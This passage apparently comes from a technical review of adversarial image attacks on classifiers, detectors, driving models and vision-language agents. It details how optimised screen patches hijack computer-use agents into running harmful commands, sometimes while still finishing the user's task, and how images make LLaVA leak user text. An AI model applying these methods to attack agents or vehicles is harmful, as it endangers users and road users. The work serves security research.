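An attacker can't print every possible dot, so Li and colleagues started from the dots a printer and camera could produce. They photographed the same scene with and without a dot, repeated this for 50 dots, and adjusted the formula to match. They then fixed the dots' size, opacity and softness, so the attack could choose only a position and one of ten colours for each of up to ten dots, about 30 choices in total. The search tried each possible position and colour for one dot at a time, kept the best, and then refined the positions with gradients.

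The film affects every picture the camera takes, so it acts as a universal perturbation. Li and colleagues designed each film to target one type of object, for example to make a classifier label keyboards as computer mice. On real video, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 52% of the time on average over five pairs of classes (the paper's abstract says 49.6%), and its accuracy fell to 27%. In a digital simulation with street signs, accuracy fell from 64% to 18%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 33% of the time on average over 50 randomly chosen labels.

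Object detectors are a harder target because they examine thousands of candidate boxes across the image. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) designed a film that hides stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. The film has several soft-edged coloured ovals. The researchers searched for ovals that would lower the detector's confidence in stop signs, disturb the boxes it draws around them and keep its confidence in other objects close to normal, favouring colours that a printer can reproduce.

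According to the abstract, the film prevented the detection of 42.27% of stop signs, while detection of other objects stayed near 80%. The introduction describes the same 42.27% as a drop in average precision, which is a different measure. The figure for other objects should be read with caution because, in much of the data, the labels treated as correct came from YOLOv5 itself. The laboratory setup pointed the camera at a screen, so it didn't test the film under ordinary road lighting.

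Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with a red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign. Because these films had no computed pattern, the results show that tinting a lens can mislead a real system, but not that the optimised ovals would.

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) simplifies the attack to a translucent strip whose position, colour, width and transparency can be adjusted. All these attacks require access to the camera, perhaps before it reaches its owner. Xue and colleagues doubt that the attacks are practical, because a person could easily spot a sticker on a lens.

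### Projected light

A projector can change how an object looks without anyone touching it or the camera, but it can only add light. The brightness that reaches the camera is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by the total light falling on it. Suppose a white wall reflects 80% of the light and the room light has a strength of 0.5, giving a brightness of 0.4. If a projector adds 0.25, the brightness rises to 0.6. On a black surface that reflects 5%, the same beam raises it only from 0.025 to 0.0375. The attacker can therefore only brighten a surface, by an amount that depends on its reflectance.

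*Projecting Trouble* (2018) describes an attack in which a projector cast a 32 by 32 pixel image, black except for one coloured pixel, onto an object. The attacker tried different positions and colours for that pixel, photographed each result and kept those that worked best. In one case, a classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. The projected pixel covered many pixels in the photograph, and the projector still gave off some light where the image was black.

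An attacker with a projector can imitate darkening by first lighting the whole object evenly, then reducing the light in some places. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) therefore uses the evenly lit object as its baseline, rather than the object with the projector off. The attack takes a pattern from PGD and corrects it for the background light, the object's reflectance and the projector's uneven response to different brightness levels. Without those corrections, the pattern that reaches the camera can differ completely from the one the attacker computed. The paper includes a test on a real stop sign.

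The mask in a projector attack depends on the scene's geometry. *SPAA* (2020) uses a mask that leaves out surfaces the projector's direct light can't reach. It also trains a neural network to predict how a projected image will look to the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to project and photograph hundreds of trial patterns. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the projector in that study was 1.5 metres from the object, and that surface material, colour and ambient light all limit such attacks. *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) also describes them as dangerous mainly in dim settings.

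### Stickers on road signs

The best-known road-sign attack uses the formula for a masked additive overlay but applies it with opaque stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) searched for a perturbation m⊙δ that would make a classifier misclassify a stop sign from different distances and angles, then put black and white stickers on a real sign. The classifier output the attacker's chosen label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

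Wiyatno and colleagues explain that the mask depended on how the attacker would alter the sign. It allowed changes anywhere for a printed poster that covers the whole sign, but only in certain places for stickers. *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) points out that choosing this mask still took expert knowledge and manual work.

A black sticker covers the red paint beneath it, so in practice this is a patch replacement. The equivalent δ depends on the light as well as the paint. If the paint's red, green and blue values are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), δ is (−0.8, −0.1, −0.1), but if shade halves those values, δ is halved too. A small additive budget wouldn't describe the stickers' effect.

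The results also apply to classifiers that receive a picture of a sign, not to every vision system in a car. Wiyatno and colleagues cite studies in which altered road signs of this kind didn't pose a danger to the object detectors of the time. Xue and colleagues later printed signs that did fool two detectors, but they altered most of the sign's red surface.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) extends the approach to stickers that work on many different road signs, using plain black or white rectangles.

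## Which parts of an image can an attacker reach?

The mask m in the formulas describes the attacker's access. In the image that the model receives, it marks every pixel whose value the attacker determined.

Suppose an agent takes a 1,000 by 800 pixel screenshot of a web page that shows an attacker's 300 by 200 pixel picture. The mask covers 60,000 of the 800,000 pixels, or 7.5%. If another window hides half the picture, the mask shrinks to 3.75%. If the user scrolls past the picture, the mask is empty and the attack can't work. The attacker's file is the same in all three cases, so the file alone doesn't determine the mask.

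| Access | Region | Who fixes its position | Is the content free? | Form that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading one's own image file | The whole image | No one, since it fills the image | Yes, unless a person will check it | Full-image additive |
| A picture in a web page | The rectangle where the page shows it | The site's layout, the browser window and the user's scrolling | Yes, within the site's rules | Patch replacement, or a masked additive overlay if the picture has to look ordinary |
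| Desktop wallpaper | The background, minus icons and open windows | The user's screen settings | Yes, but the user has to want the picture | Masked additive overlay |
| A sticker in a scene | The surface it covers, as the camera sees it | The attacker picks the surface, and the camera's position does the rest | Anything a printer can produce | Patch replacement |
| A film on a lens | Blurry spots in the same place in every picture | The attacker, when applying the film | No, only soft, translucent colours | Blended overlay |

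On a web page or a desktop, the attacker also chooses the picture from which the budget is measured.

### Pictures on an agent's screen

An operating-system agent is a vision-language model that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse clicks or keystrokes. Aichberger and colleagues tested whether a slightly altered picture on the screen could take control of such an agent. They placed the picture either in the middle of a desktop wallpaper or in a post on the social network Bluesky.

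The screenshots were 3,239 by 2,159 pixels. The altered part of the wallpaper was 1,000 pixels square, or 14.3% of the screen, and the picture in the post was 900 pixels square, or 11.6%. The paper describes both as about one-seventh. Each pixel value could change by at most 25/255, in whole 8-bit steps. On the wallpaper, the researchers faded the perturbation away from the centre to hide it, which reduced the average limit inside the region to about 3/255. Under the earlier equal-weights calculation for linear scores, the post could have as much effect as full-image noise of 2.9/255, while the wallpaper could match only about 0.4/255, less than half of one 8-bit step.

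The agent further constrains the attacker by running each screenshot through a screen parser before the model sees it. The parser finds the buttons, icons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. The model receives both the marked screenshot and the list. A box drawn over the attacker's picture would overwrite some of the altered pixels. A new box elsewhere would change both the image and the list, which might stop the attack from working.

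Aichberger and colleagues therefore required that no box overlap the region and that the perturbation leave the parser's output unchanged. If the parser puts a box on a picture in a post, the attacker can switch to a different picture. The parser has no usable gradient, so the attack can't use gradients to avoid creating new boxes and has to check for them during the search. In the experiments, the perturbation never caused a box to appear inside the region, probably because the changes were small.

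### New tasks, screens and models

An attack counted as successful only if the model's output exactly matched a short program the attacker had chosen. One program was meant to overload the computer's memory, and the other opened an explicit website. Aichberger and colleagues fitted some pictures to a single task and screen, and others to every combination of 12 tasks and 12 screens. They tested the pictures on 12 new tasks, 12 new screens and a different parser. The rates below are for a model that always chooses the most likely next token (a word or part of one).

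| Picture and program | Fitted to one screen: new tasks | Fitted to one screen: new screens | Fitted to 12 screens: new tasks and screens | Fitted to 12 screens: new parser as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, memory | 91% | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Wallpaper, website | 78% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Post, memory | 57% | 0% | 100% | 62% |
| Post, website | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98% |

A picture fitted to one screen often worked when the user asked for something else, but never when the rest of the screen changed. Fitting it to 12 screens made it work on new screens, for the same reason that training a patch on many photographs makes it work on new backgrounds. When the model chose its words with ordinary random sampling, the picture worked between 75% and 90% of the time on new tasks and screens.

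The new screens differed only outside the attacker's picture. On the desktop, the icons were in different places but never covered the altered region. On Bluesky, the other posts varied but the attacker's post always came first. The tests therefore show that the attack can still work when the surroundings change, but they don't show whether it works when the picture is in a new position.

Changing the parser lowered success considerably in three of the four cases. With the new parser, the choice of tasks made little difference, but new screens still lowered success. For example, the wallpaper's success rate for the memory program was 78% on the original screens and 60% on new ones. A different parser draws different boxes and describes them differently. The new one may also have drawn boxes on the attacker's picture, since the search kept that region clear only for the original parser.

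The attack also succeeded less often when the agent had already taken several steps. In one test, the agent first had to open a browser and find Bluesky, and the model's input included a record of those steps. On new screens, the success rate fell from 100% to 67% for the memory program and to 42% for the website. The researchers inserted the altered picture into screenshots after the agent had reached the site, so they didn't fully test an agent coming across a live post.

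Aichberger and colleagues fitted one wallpaper to three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from 2024. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on each, even with random sampling. It succeeded 0% of the time on a fourth version, the base model with 90 billion parameters, although one of the first three was that same model with further training to follow instructions.

Requiring an exact match may hide some of the picture's influence on the fourth model. The memory program is 33 tokens long, so a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole program only 3% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues say that the picture made the program slightly more likely, but this is of little use to an attacker who needs the whole program.

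They also argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that succeeded one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. That is true if failures happen by chance, for example because few agents happen to see the picture. But if the picture never works on a particular model, it won't compromise any agents that run on that model, however many people use them.

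### From text to real effects

In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues traced attacks through to their effects on the computer. Their patch covered 700 by 500 pixels, which would be 17% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. They kept it within about 32/255 of a starting picture and fitted it using white-box access to each agent's own model.

The 600 cases combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages, four ordinary tasks and five models. The researchers checked whether the model's output contained the attacker's text, whether the agent's software recognised it as the intended action, and whether the action had its intended effect on the computer, such as copying a private file or stopping a service.

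| Model | Attacker's text appeared | Software recognised the action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 real effects. The rate for the other four models together is 11.5%. UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time but never carried out the attack, often because it clicked in the wrong place or repeated an action. Aichberger and colleagues' success rates also count only the model's output, although an exact match in the required format should at least get past the agent's software.

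In some successful cases, the agent ran the harmful command and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed anything wrong.

The study may overestimate the risk for agents doing other kinds of work, because all four ordinary tasks required the agent to open a terminal (a window for typing commands), and the attacks needed one too. An agent booking a hotel would have had to depart much further from its task to carry out the attack.

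It is also unclear why the figure falls from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues call the first measure "offline" in one place but list it among the results from live web pages in another. If it was measured on stored screenshots, some of the fall may be due to the browser cropping, compressing or slightly shifting the patch rather than to the agent's software rejecting the output.

### When the patch moves

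In all 600 cases, Liu and colleagues put the patch in the position they had trained it for. In a separate test, they tried one position from training and eight others around it, with 12 trials at each. The attacker's text appeared in 11 of the 12 trials at the original position and in none of the 96 trials at the others. They describe the other positions as nearby but don't give the distances in their text.

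The patch may be so sensitive to being moved because of how vision transformers process an image. If the model cuts the screenshot into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, moving the patch 8 pixels to the right fills each square with half of one old square and half of its neighbour. Moving it 16 pixels keeps the contents of each square intact, but the model also encodes each square's position, so its input still changes. A patch trained in only one place can come to depend on both how the squares divide it and where those squares are.

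LaVAN's single-photograph patches were just as fragile and stopped working after a shift of one pixel. But the patches that Karmon and colleagues trained at many positions worked in most places. The *AgentHijack* result therefore shows that a patch trained in one place may be useless elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out a patch that works anywhere on a screen. If the 96 failures were independent, the true success rate at the shifted positions would probably be below about 3%, but they aren't fully independent because they all involve the same optimised patch.

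The attacker's limited control over position therefore matters as much as the size of the region. A picture in a web page moves when the user resizes the window, zooms or scrolls, or when the site adds a banner above it. Suppose the picture lands exactly where the attacker expected on one visit in five, and the attack fails otherwise. A success rate of 92% at the right position then becomes 18% over all visits. If about a quarter of those successes lead to a real effect, as in the 600 cases, the final rate is around 4%.

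Wallpaper is more predictable because it stays in the same place on every screen with the same resolution and settings, but a full-screen window hides it from the agent. An attacker who owns the whole web page can fix the picture's position within the layout, but can't choose the size of the visitor's window.

### Panels beside the road

As a car approaches a roadside advertisement, the advertisement grows in the camera image and moves towards the edge. At half the distance, it is twice as wide and covers four times the area. An attacker can't control this movement, so the advertisement's content has to work over a range of sizes and positions.

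*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested such patches in a driving simulator, against three vision-language models that recommend a car's next action. In one scene, a pedestrian was using a crossing ahead, and a patch one metre square filled an advertising panel on a bus shelter. It was meant to make the models recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch two metres wide and one metre high on a highway billboard was meant to make them recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The attack could set the patch's pixels to any value in the normal range, so this is patch replacement.

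The bus-shelter patch took up 5% to 7% of the width of the camera image when the car was 10 metres from the crossing. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, that is 96 to 134 pixels, and a square of that size covers less than 1% of the picture. One of the models, Dolphins, works with images 336 pixels wide. If it shrinks the whole camera image to that width, the patch is 17 to 24 pixels across, so most of its fine detail is lost.

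| Model | Unsafe action without a patch | With the bus-shelter patch | With the billboard patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

These rates are shares of video frames, not of trips that would have ended in a crash. The study compares the patches with scenes that have no patch, and reports no results for a panel of random pixels. In the robot tests by Xu and colleagues, random pixels alone nearly doubled one model's failure rate, so part of the effect here may come from the panel looking unusual.

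The highway figures are inconsistent. Fernandez and colleagues say that all the attacks failed at 30 metres or more and at less than 5 metres. They took frames half a second apart from a car travelling at 85 km/h, which covers almost 12 metres in that time. At most three frames can fall between 30 and 5 metres, but they report an average of 6.9 to 7.8 successful frames in a row. Unless the car slowed sharply, either the distances or the success rates must be wrong. The bus-shelter scene doesn't have this problem, because the car was travelling at only 30 km/h.

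*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) selects the region to attack automatically in photographs of real streets. A language model suggests a surface where someone could plausibly put a patch, and a search then adjusts the patch's shape and content together. The final region covers at most about 1% of the image, which is the area of a 120 by 120 pixel square in a 1,600 by 900 photograph. The aim was to make a model report a stop sign that wasn't there.

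Across 992 photographs, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 26.1% on GPT-4.1, 25.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The lowest rate among the 12 models was 10.9%. The attackers used only open image encoders, so these are black-box results. Adjusting the shape helped only a little, since a fixed square still succeeded 37.9% of the time on GPT-4o.

Guo and colleagues write the attack as patch replacement, but they start from the photograph itself and keep each pixel value within 16/255 of the original. In the digital tests, the attack is therefore a masked additive overlay. A printed version would have to match the wall or sign behind it almost exactly, and shade would further reduce the small differences between them. Guo and colleagues also tried the attack in ten real scenes and show one where it worked, but give no success rate for the ten. The digital results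 are therefore weak evidence about what a printed patch could do.

### The altered region and the affected region

The bus-shelter patch altered only the panel but also affected what the models' output said about the crossing, much as other patches made DETR miss objects elsewhere in an image. With the patch, the share of frames in which Dolphins' output mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92.3% to 21.2%. OmniDrive's rate fell from 89.7% to 34.8% and LeapVAD's from 94.6% to 48.2%.

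These figures come from a search for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing" in the models' descriptions. The search would count a sentence saying there is no pedestrian as a detection, so the models may have missed more pedestrians than the figures suggest. But the attack rewarded answers that described a clear road, so a model might have left out the pedestrian because the patch changed what it wrote, even if its vision encoder still registered a person.

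The altered region can also be larger than the affected one. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack to protect privacy. The owner of a photograph alters it so that a vision-language model can't recognise one chosen object but can still describe the rest. The owner draws a box around the object, but the attack also changes pixels outside the box.

VIP adds a perturbation δ to the image x without a mask, so δ can change any pixel. The box appears only in the objective, which makes the vision encoder pay less attention to the squares inside it and shrinks their values, the lists of numbers that attention averages. VIP is therefore a full-image additive attack, although it targets only the region inside the box, and it suits an attacker who controls the whole file.

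Which pixels an attack changes depends on its objective. In the encoder's first layer, each square's value depends only on that square's own pixels, so an attack that shrinks only these values changes pixels only inside the box. Attention depends on every square, so an attack on attention can change pixels anywhere. In later layers, an attack on values alone can also change pixels outside the box, because each square's values contain information from the rest of the image.

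The researchers tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models originally detected every chosen object. LLaVA, where the attack used only the first layer, still detected 58.3% of the objects after an attack on values alone, 7.0% after an attack on attention alone, and 1.7% after an attack on both. The values-only attack, which had to stay inside the box, was by far the weakest. But the attacks also had different objectives, so the freedom to change other pixels may not be the only reason for the gap.

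The main experiments did not limit the size of the changes. With both parts of the objective, BLIP-2 still detected 6.1% of the objects and InstructBLIP 10.5%. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues limited each change to 20/255, those rates rose to 30.8% and 39.6%. Hiding an object this way therefore often takes larger changes, which are easiest to see in flat areas such as a plain wall.

The evidence that the rest of the picture survives is weaker. The boxes covered 62% to 63% of the image on average, so the attack hid most of the picture. The detection test asked whether the object was present, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have passed. Captions before and after the attack had average similarity scores between 0.30 and 0.51, where identical captions score 1. The attack is meant to cause some of that difference, since a caption that leaves out the main object should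 change. Asking the models about objects outside the box would better test whether the effect is local.

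## How do success and visibility trade off?

Changing more pixels, or changing each pixel more, usually makes an attack succeed more often but also makes it easier to see. Results from separate papers don't reliably show which form of perturbation works best at a given level of visibility, because the papers attack different models for different purposes. A few studies have tested several forms on the same model.

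### Noise and patches on one model

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) attacked a version of LLaVA built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, using the model's gradients. In the easier of two tasks, the altered image had to make the model answer every instruction with the same sentence directing the user to a malicious website. In the harder task, the image had to make the model write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker, so part of the output changed with every instruction.

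Each image was trained on instructions from a large public collection and tested on 1,000 others. An attack succeeded if the reply matched the target sentence exactly or, in the harder task, was a valid command containing the user's text. Some patches stayed in one place, while others were placed at random each time, in both training and testing.

| Permitted change | Share of the image | Fixed sentence | Leaked text |
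|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Noise, 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
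| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |

Success rises very steeply with budget and area. Part of the steepness comes from the scoring, which counts a sentence with one wrong word the same as an unrelated answer.

The fixed patches did worse than the equal-weights calculation for linear scores predicts. By that calculation, a 40-pixel patch should have about the same effect as noise of 4/255, but the noise produced the sentence 94% of the time and the patch never did. A 60-pixel patch should match noise of about 9/255, yet it leaked the user's text only 4% of the time.

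The patch's drop in success from 95% to 4% on the harder task may be partly due to how the search was run. Bailey and colleagues used a step size of 3 for patches in the first task and 0.3 in the second, but kept the step size for noise the same. Other figures suggest that the search didn't always find the best image. Noise made the model leak text 80% of the time at 4/255 but 73% at 8/255, although the larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does. In a third task, where the goal was to make the model comply with harmful requests, success was 92% at 16/255 but 64% with no limit. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the search with no limit produced images that make the model write an agreeable opening line without the answer that should follow it.

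A patch that has to work in many places needs far more area. The moving patches also had limited room to move. In a 224 by 224 image, a 160-pixel patch can shift by at most 64 pixels, so it always covers a 96 by 96 square in the middle. A 120-pixel patch always covers only a 16 by 16 square, which may be one reason it failed. Even so, training at random positions gave these patches a tolerance to changes in position that the *AgentHijack* patch, trained in one place, lacked completely.

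The moving patches were also the most conspicuous, because recognisable words and objects appeared in them during training. These words and objects may have helped the patches keep working after random noise and JPEG compression, which stopped many of the other attacks. But Bailey and colleagues call this test preliminary. The moving patches that worked also covered at least half the image, so their size may explain their robustness. Full-image noise, too, withstood added random noise better when its budget was larger.

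### One change for many images

Noise did worse than patches when one perturbation had to work on many photographs. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for a universal perturbation that would make LLaVA-1.5 output a threatening sentence whenever the question contained a trigger word, and answer normally otherwise. They tried noise over the whole image, a square in each corner, and a narrow frame around the edge. The table gives the share of 200 test examples in which the trigger produced the exact sentence.

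| Form | 7B model, fitted to 40 examples | 7B model, fitted to 80 | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 48/255 | 56.5% | 84.0% | 45.0% |
| Corner squares, 48 pixels wide | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Frame, 6 pixels wide | 89.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% |

If the images were 336 pixels square, the usual input size for LLaVA-1.5, the squares covered 8% of each image and the frame 7%. The noise had twelve times the budget that was enough for Bailey and colleagues' fixed sentence. It also damaged answers without the trigger more than the squares or the frame did. For the 7B model fitted to 40 examples, these answers had a BLEU score of 30 with the noise and about 45 with the squares or the frame. BLEU measures the word sequences shared with the original answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

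The difference probably comes from the number of host images. Bailey and colleagues' noise only had to work on the picture it was made for, with any instruction, while Lu and colleagues' noise had to work on new pictures, which is harder for noise than for a patch. Doubling the number of training examples brought the noise close to the other two forms, which fits this explanation.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. Ai and colleagues' HardPatch attack uses only the model's text answers, and in that setting full-image noise needed a budget of 64/255 to perform about as well as replacing up to four cells. With gradients, Bailey and colleagues needed only 4/255, although for a different goal and a different version of LLaVA.

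*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a similar threshold for patches in attacks on OpenVLA, a robot model. The attacks had modest success when the patch covered 1% of the image or less, but succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. These figures are averages over three runs with different random starting points. The runs differed most when the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image, so a single run near the threshold can be misleading. The study varied the size of one kind of patch and didn't compare it with noise. None of these studies compares noise with patches on a current commercial model.

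### Putting a number on visibility

A person may notice a change of 8/255 on a blank wall but miss the same change in grass, so researchers use several measures of visibility besides the budget.

The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It averages the squared changes over all pixel values and converts the result to decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / average squared change).

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change to the image. Noise that moves every pixel value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30 decibels. PSNR does not depend on where the changes are or what surrounds them.

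The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)).

Here μ is a window's average brightness and σ² is the variance of its brightness. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The final score is the average over all windows.

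Unlike PSNR, SSIM takes texture into account. If an attacker adds random noise of 8/255 to a flat grey window, the score is 0.0009 / (0.00098 + 0.0009), or 0.48, because the original has no variance. In a textured window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a score of 0.99.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues saw this effect when they tested limits for VIP, their method for hiding an object from a vision-language model. When they capped each change at 0.2 (51/255), the images got worse quality scores than with no cap. They think the cap led the search to solutions with more visible changes in flat areas.

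Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs the original and perturbed images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. A score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS can detect differences that simple pixel statistics miss, but because adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb a network's features, it may give a high score to a change that people can barely see.

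A related measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses network features to compare two whole sets of images. Guo and colleagues used it on 100 street photographs and found that larger patches and budgets raised the success rate but also raised the FID, meaning the altered photographs looked less like the originals.

Asking people is the most direct way to measure visibility, but their answers depend on what they are asked to do. Someone who compares two versions of a photograph side by side will notice much more than someone who glances at one of them.

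### Why whole-image averages flatter a patch

PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so a small, glaring patch can score well because most pixels didn't change. On a mid-grey 224 by 224 image, a 10 by 10 square of pure black and white pixels has a PSNR of 33 decibels, better than the 30 decibels for faint noise of 8/255. Inside the square alone, the PSNR is only 6 decibels.

SSIM has the same problem. If a patch covers a share s of the image and everything else stays the same, then

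whole-image SSIM ≈ 1 − s × (1 − SSIM inside the patch).

A patch that covers 14% of the image and destroys everything beneath it still scores about 0.86, or slightly less because windows that straddle the patch's edge also change.

*IAP*, by Dutta and Zhang, reports scores for both the patch and the whole image. They varied the size of their "invisible" patch on Swin Transformer Base, a transformer-based image classifier:

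| Share of the image | Success rate | SSIM inside the patch | SSIM of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.991 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 |

The whole-image score barely changes with patch size, but the score inside the patch shows that the smallest patch changed its region far more than the largest did. With this method, a larger patch was both more effective and better hidden because the attack could spread its changes over more pixels. An opaque patch, by contrast, usually gets more conspicuous as it grows.

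### Placing and colouring an invisible patch

Dutta and Zhang look for a place that matters to the model but where people are unlikely to notice changes. For every possible position, they add up the following ratio over the pixels that the patch would cover:

importance to the model / sensitivity of human sight.

The importance comes from Grad-CAM, which maps the areas a classifier relies on. The sensitivity is 1/(σ + λ), where σ reflects how much neighbouring pixels vary and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the sensitivity is the same as multiplying by σ + λ.

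Suppose a dog's smooth nose has an importance of 0.9 and a σ of 0.05, while its fur has an importance of 0.5 and a σ of 0.3. Ignoring λ, each nose pixel scores 0.045 and each fur pixel 0.15, so the patch goes on the fur. The method computes σ from the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. A straight vertical or horizontal edge varies in only one direction, so it gets a low σ and the patch tends to avoid it.

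The patch starts as a copy of the pixels it covers. At each step, the attack multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, making larger changes in textured areas. A pixel of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might become (0.72, 0.36, 0.12), which is brighter but has the same hue. The attack stops when the network gives the target class a probability of 90%, or after 1,000 steps.

Dutta and Zhang compared this attack with four others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The target class was "toaster", and every patch was 84 pixels square, or 14% of the image. The blended patch used Li and Ji's method with an opacity of 0.4. Masked PGD is projected gradient descent confined to the patch, with a budget of 16/255. The table below gives the lowest and highest success rates across four networks, and its other columns are for Swin Transformer Base.

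| Attack | Success rate | SSIM inside the patch | SSIM of the whole image | LPIPS inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 97.9–100% | 0.003 | 0.830 | 0.77 |
| LaVAN | 93.6–100% | 0.004 | 0.820 | 0.78 |
| Blended patch | 83.7–93.7% | 0.360 | 0.880 | 0.54 |
| Masked PGD | 70.5–98.8% | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.20 |
| IAP | 99.1–99.6% | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.07 |

The two opaque patches make the photograph beneath them unrecognisable. The blended patch was easier to see than masked PGD and succeeded less often on three of the four networks, so making an ordinary patch semi-transparent was a poor way to hide it. IAP scored as the least visible attack on all four networks and almost always succeeded.

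LPIPS and SSIM give somewhat different results for attacks on the VGG16 network. Masked PGD had nearly the same SSIM on all four networks, but its LPIPS was 0.32 on VGG16 and between 0.19 and 0.24 on the others. LPIPS often uses features from VGG or a similar network, so its higher value on VGG16 may reflect changes designed to disrupt such features.

The patch is hard to see mainly because of the rule for updating its colours. When Dutta and Zhang replaced this rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that can change each colour separately, success rose from 99.4% to 100% but the SSIM inside the patch fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The objective also has a term that penalises visible changes, but it barely affected the SSIM, which was 0.943 without the term and at most 0.946 with it.

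The same method shows a direct trade-off on a small patch. With a patch covering 6% of the image and up to 500 steps, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time, and the SSIM inside the patch was 0.870. Raising the limit to 3,500 steps increased success to 98.6% but lowered the SSIM to 0.834.

Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 people 20 image pairs, each with a clean photograph and an altered copy. Half the copies came from IAP and half from masked PGD. Participants could choose the left image, the right image, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They picked out the altered copy 94.5% of the time for masked PGD and 4.2% for IAP.

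All the participants had a background in machine learning and could compare the images side by side, which makes the result for IAP more impressive. But the "both clean" option let them ignore a faint suspicion. If they had been forced to choose left or right, accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing would have shown that they could partly see the differences. Many papers treat a budget of 16/255 as nearly invisible, and the result for masked PGD is a reason to doubt that.

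IAP's invisibility applies to digital images. To test printed patches, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead of the host's pixels. These patches caused a wrong label 70% of the time on average, but they were ordinary visible stickers.

### Do targeted attacks need unlimited changes?

In Dutta and Zhang's experiments, masked PGD made three of the four networks classify 96.5% to 98.8% of photographs as "toaster" without changing any value by more than 16/255. This contradicts their claim that "unbounded perturbations are essential" for targeted attacks with a patch. By the equal-weights calculation, changing 14% of the image within the 16/255 limit has only as much effect as full-image noise of about 2.3/255.

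Bounded attacks on a region of an image have also achieved harder goals. Aichberger and colleagues altered screenshots to make a model output exact programs, and Guo and colleagues altered street photographs to make a model report false stop signs.

Limiting the overlay to 16/255 reduces success against some networks, though it is enough against others. Masked PGD succeeded 70.5% of the time on Swin Transformer Base, compared with 99.4% for IAP. In a separate face recognition test with three target identities, Masked PGD averaged 67.1% success on ResNet-50, compared with 94.5% for IAP.

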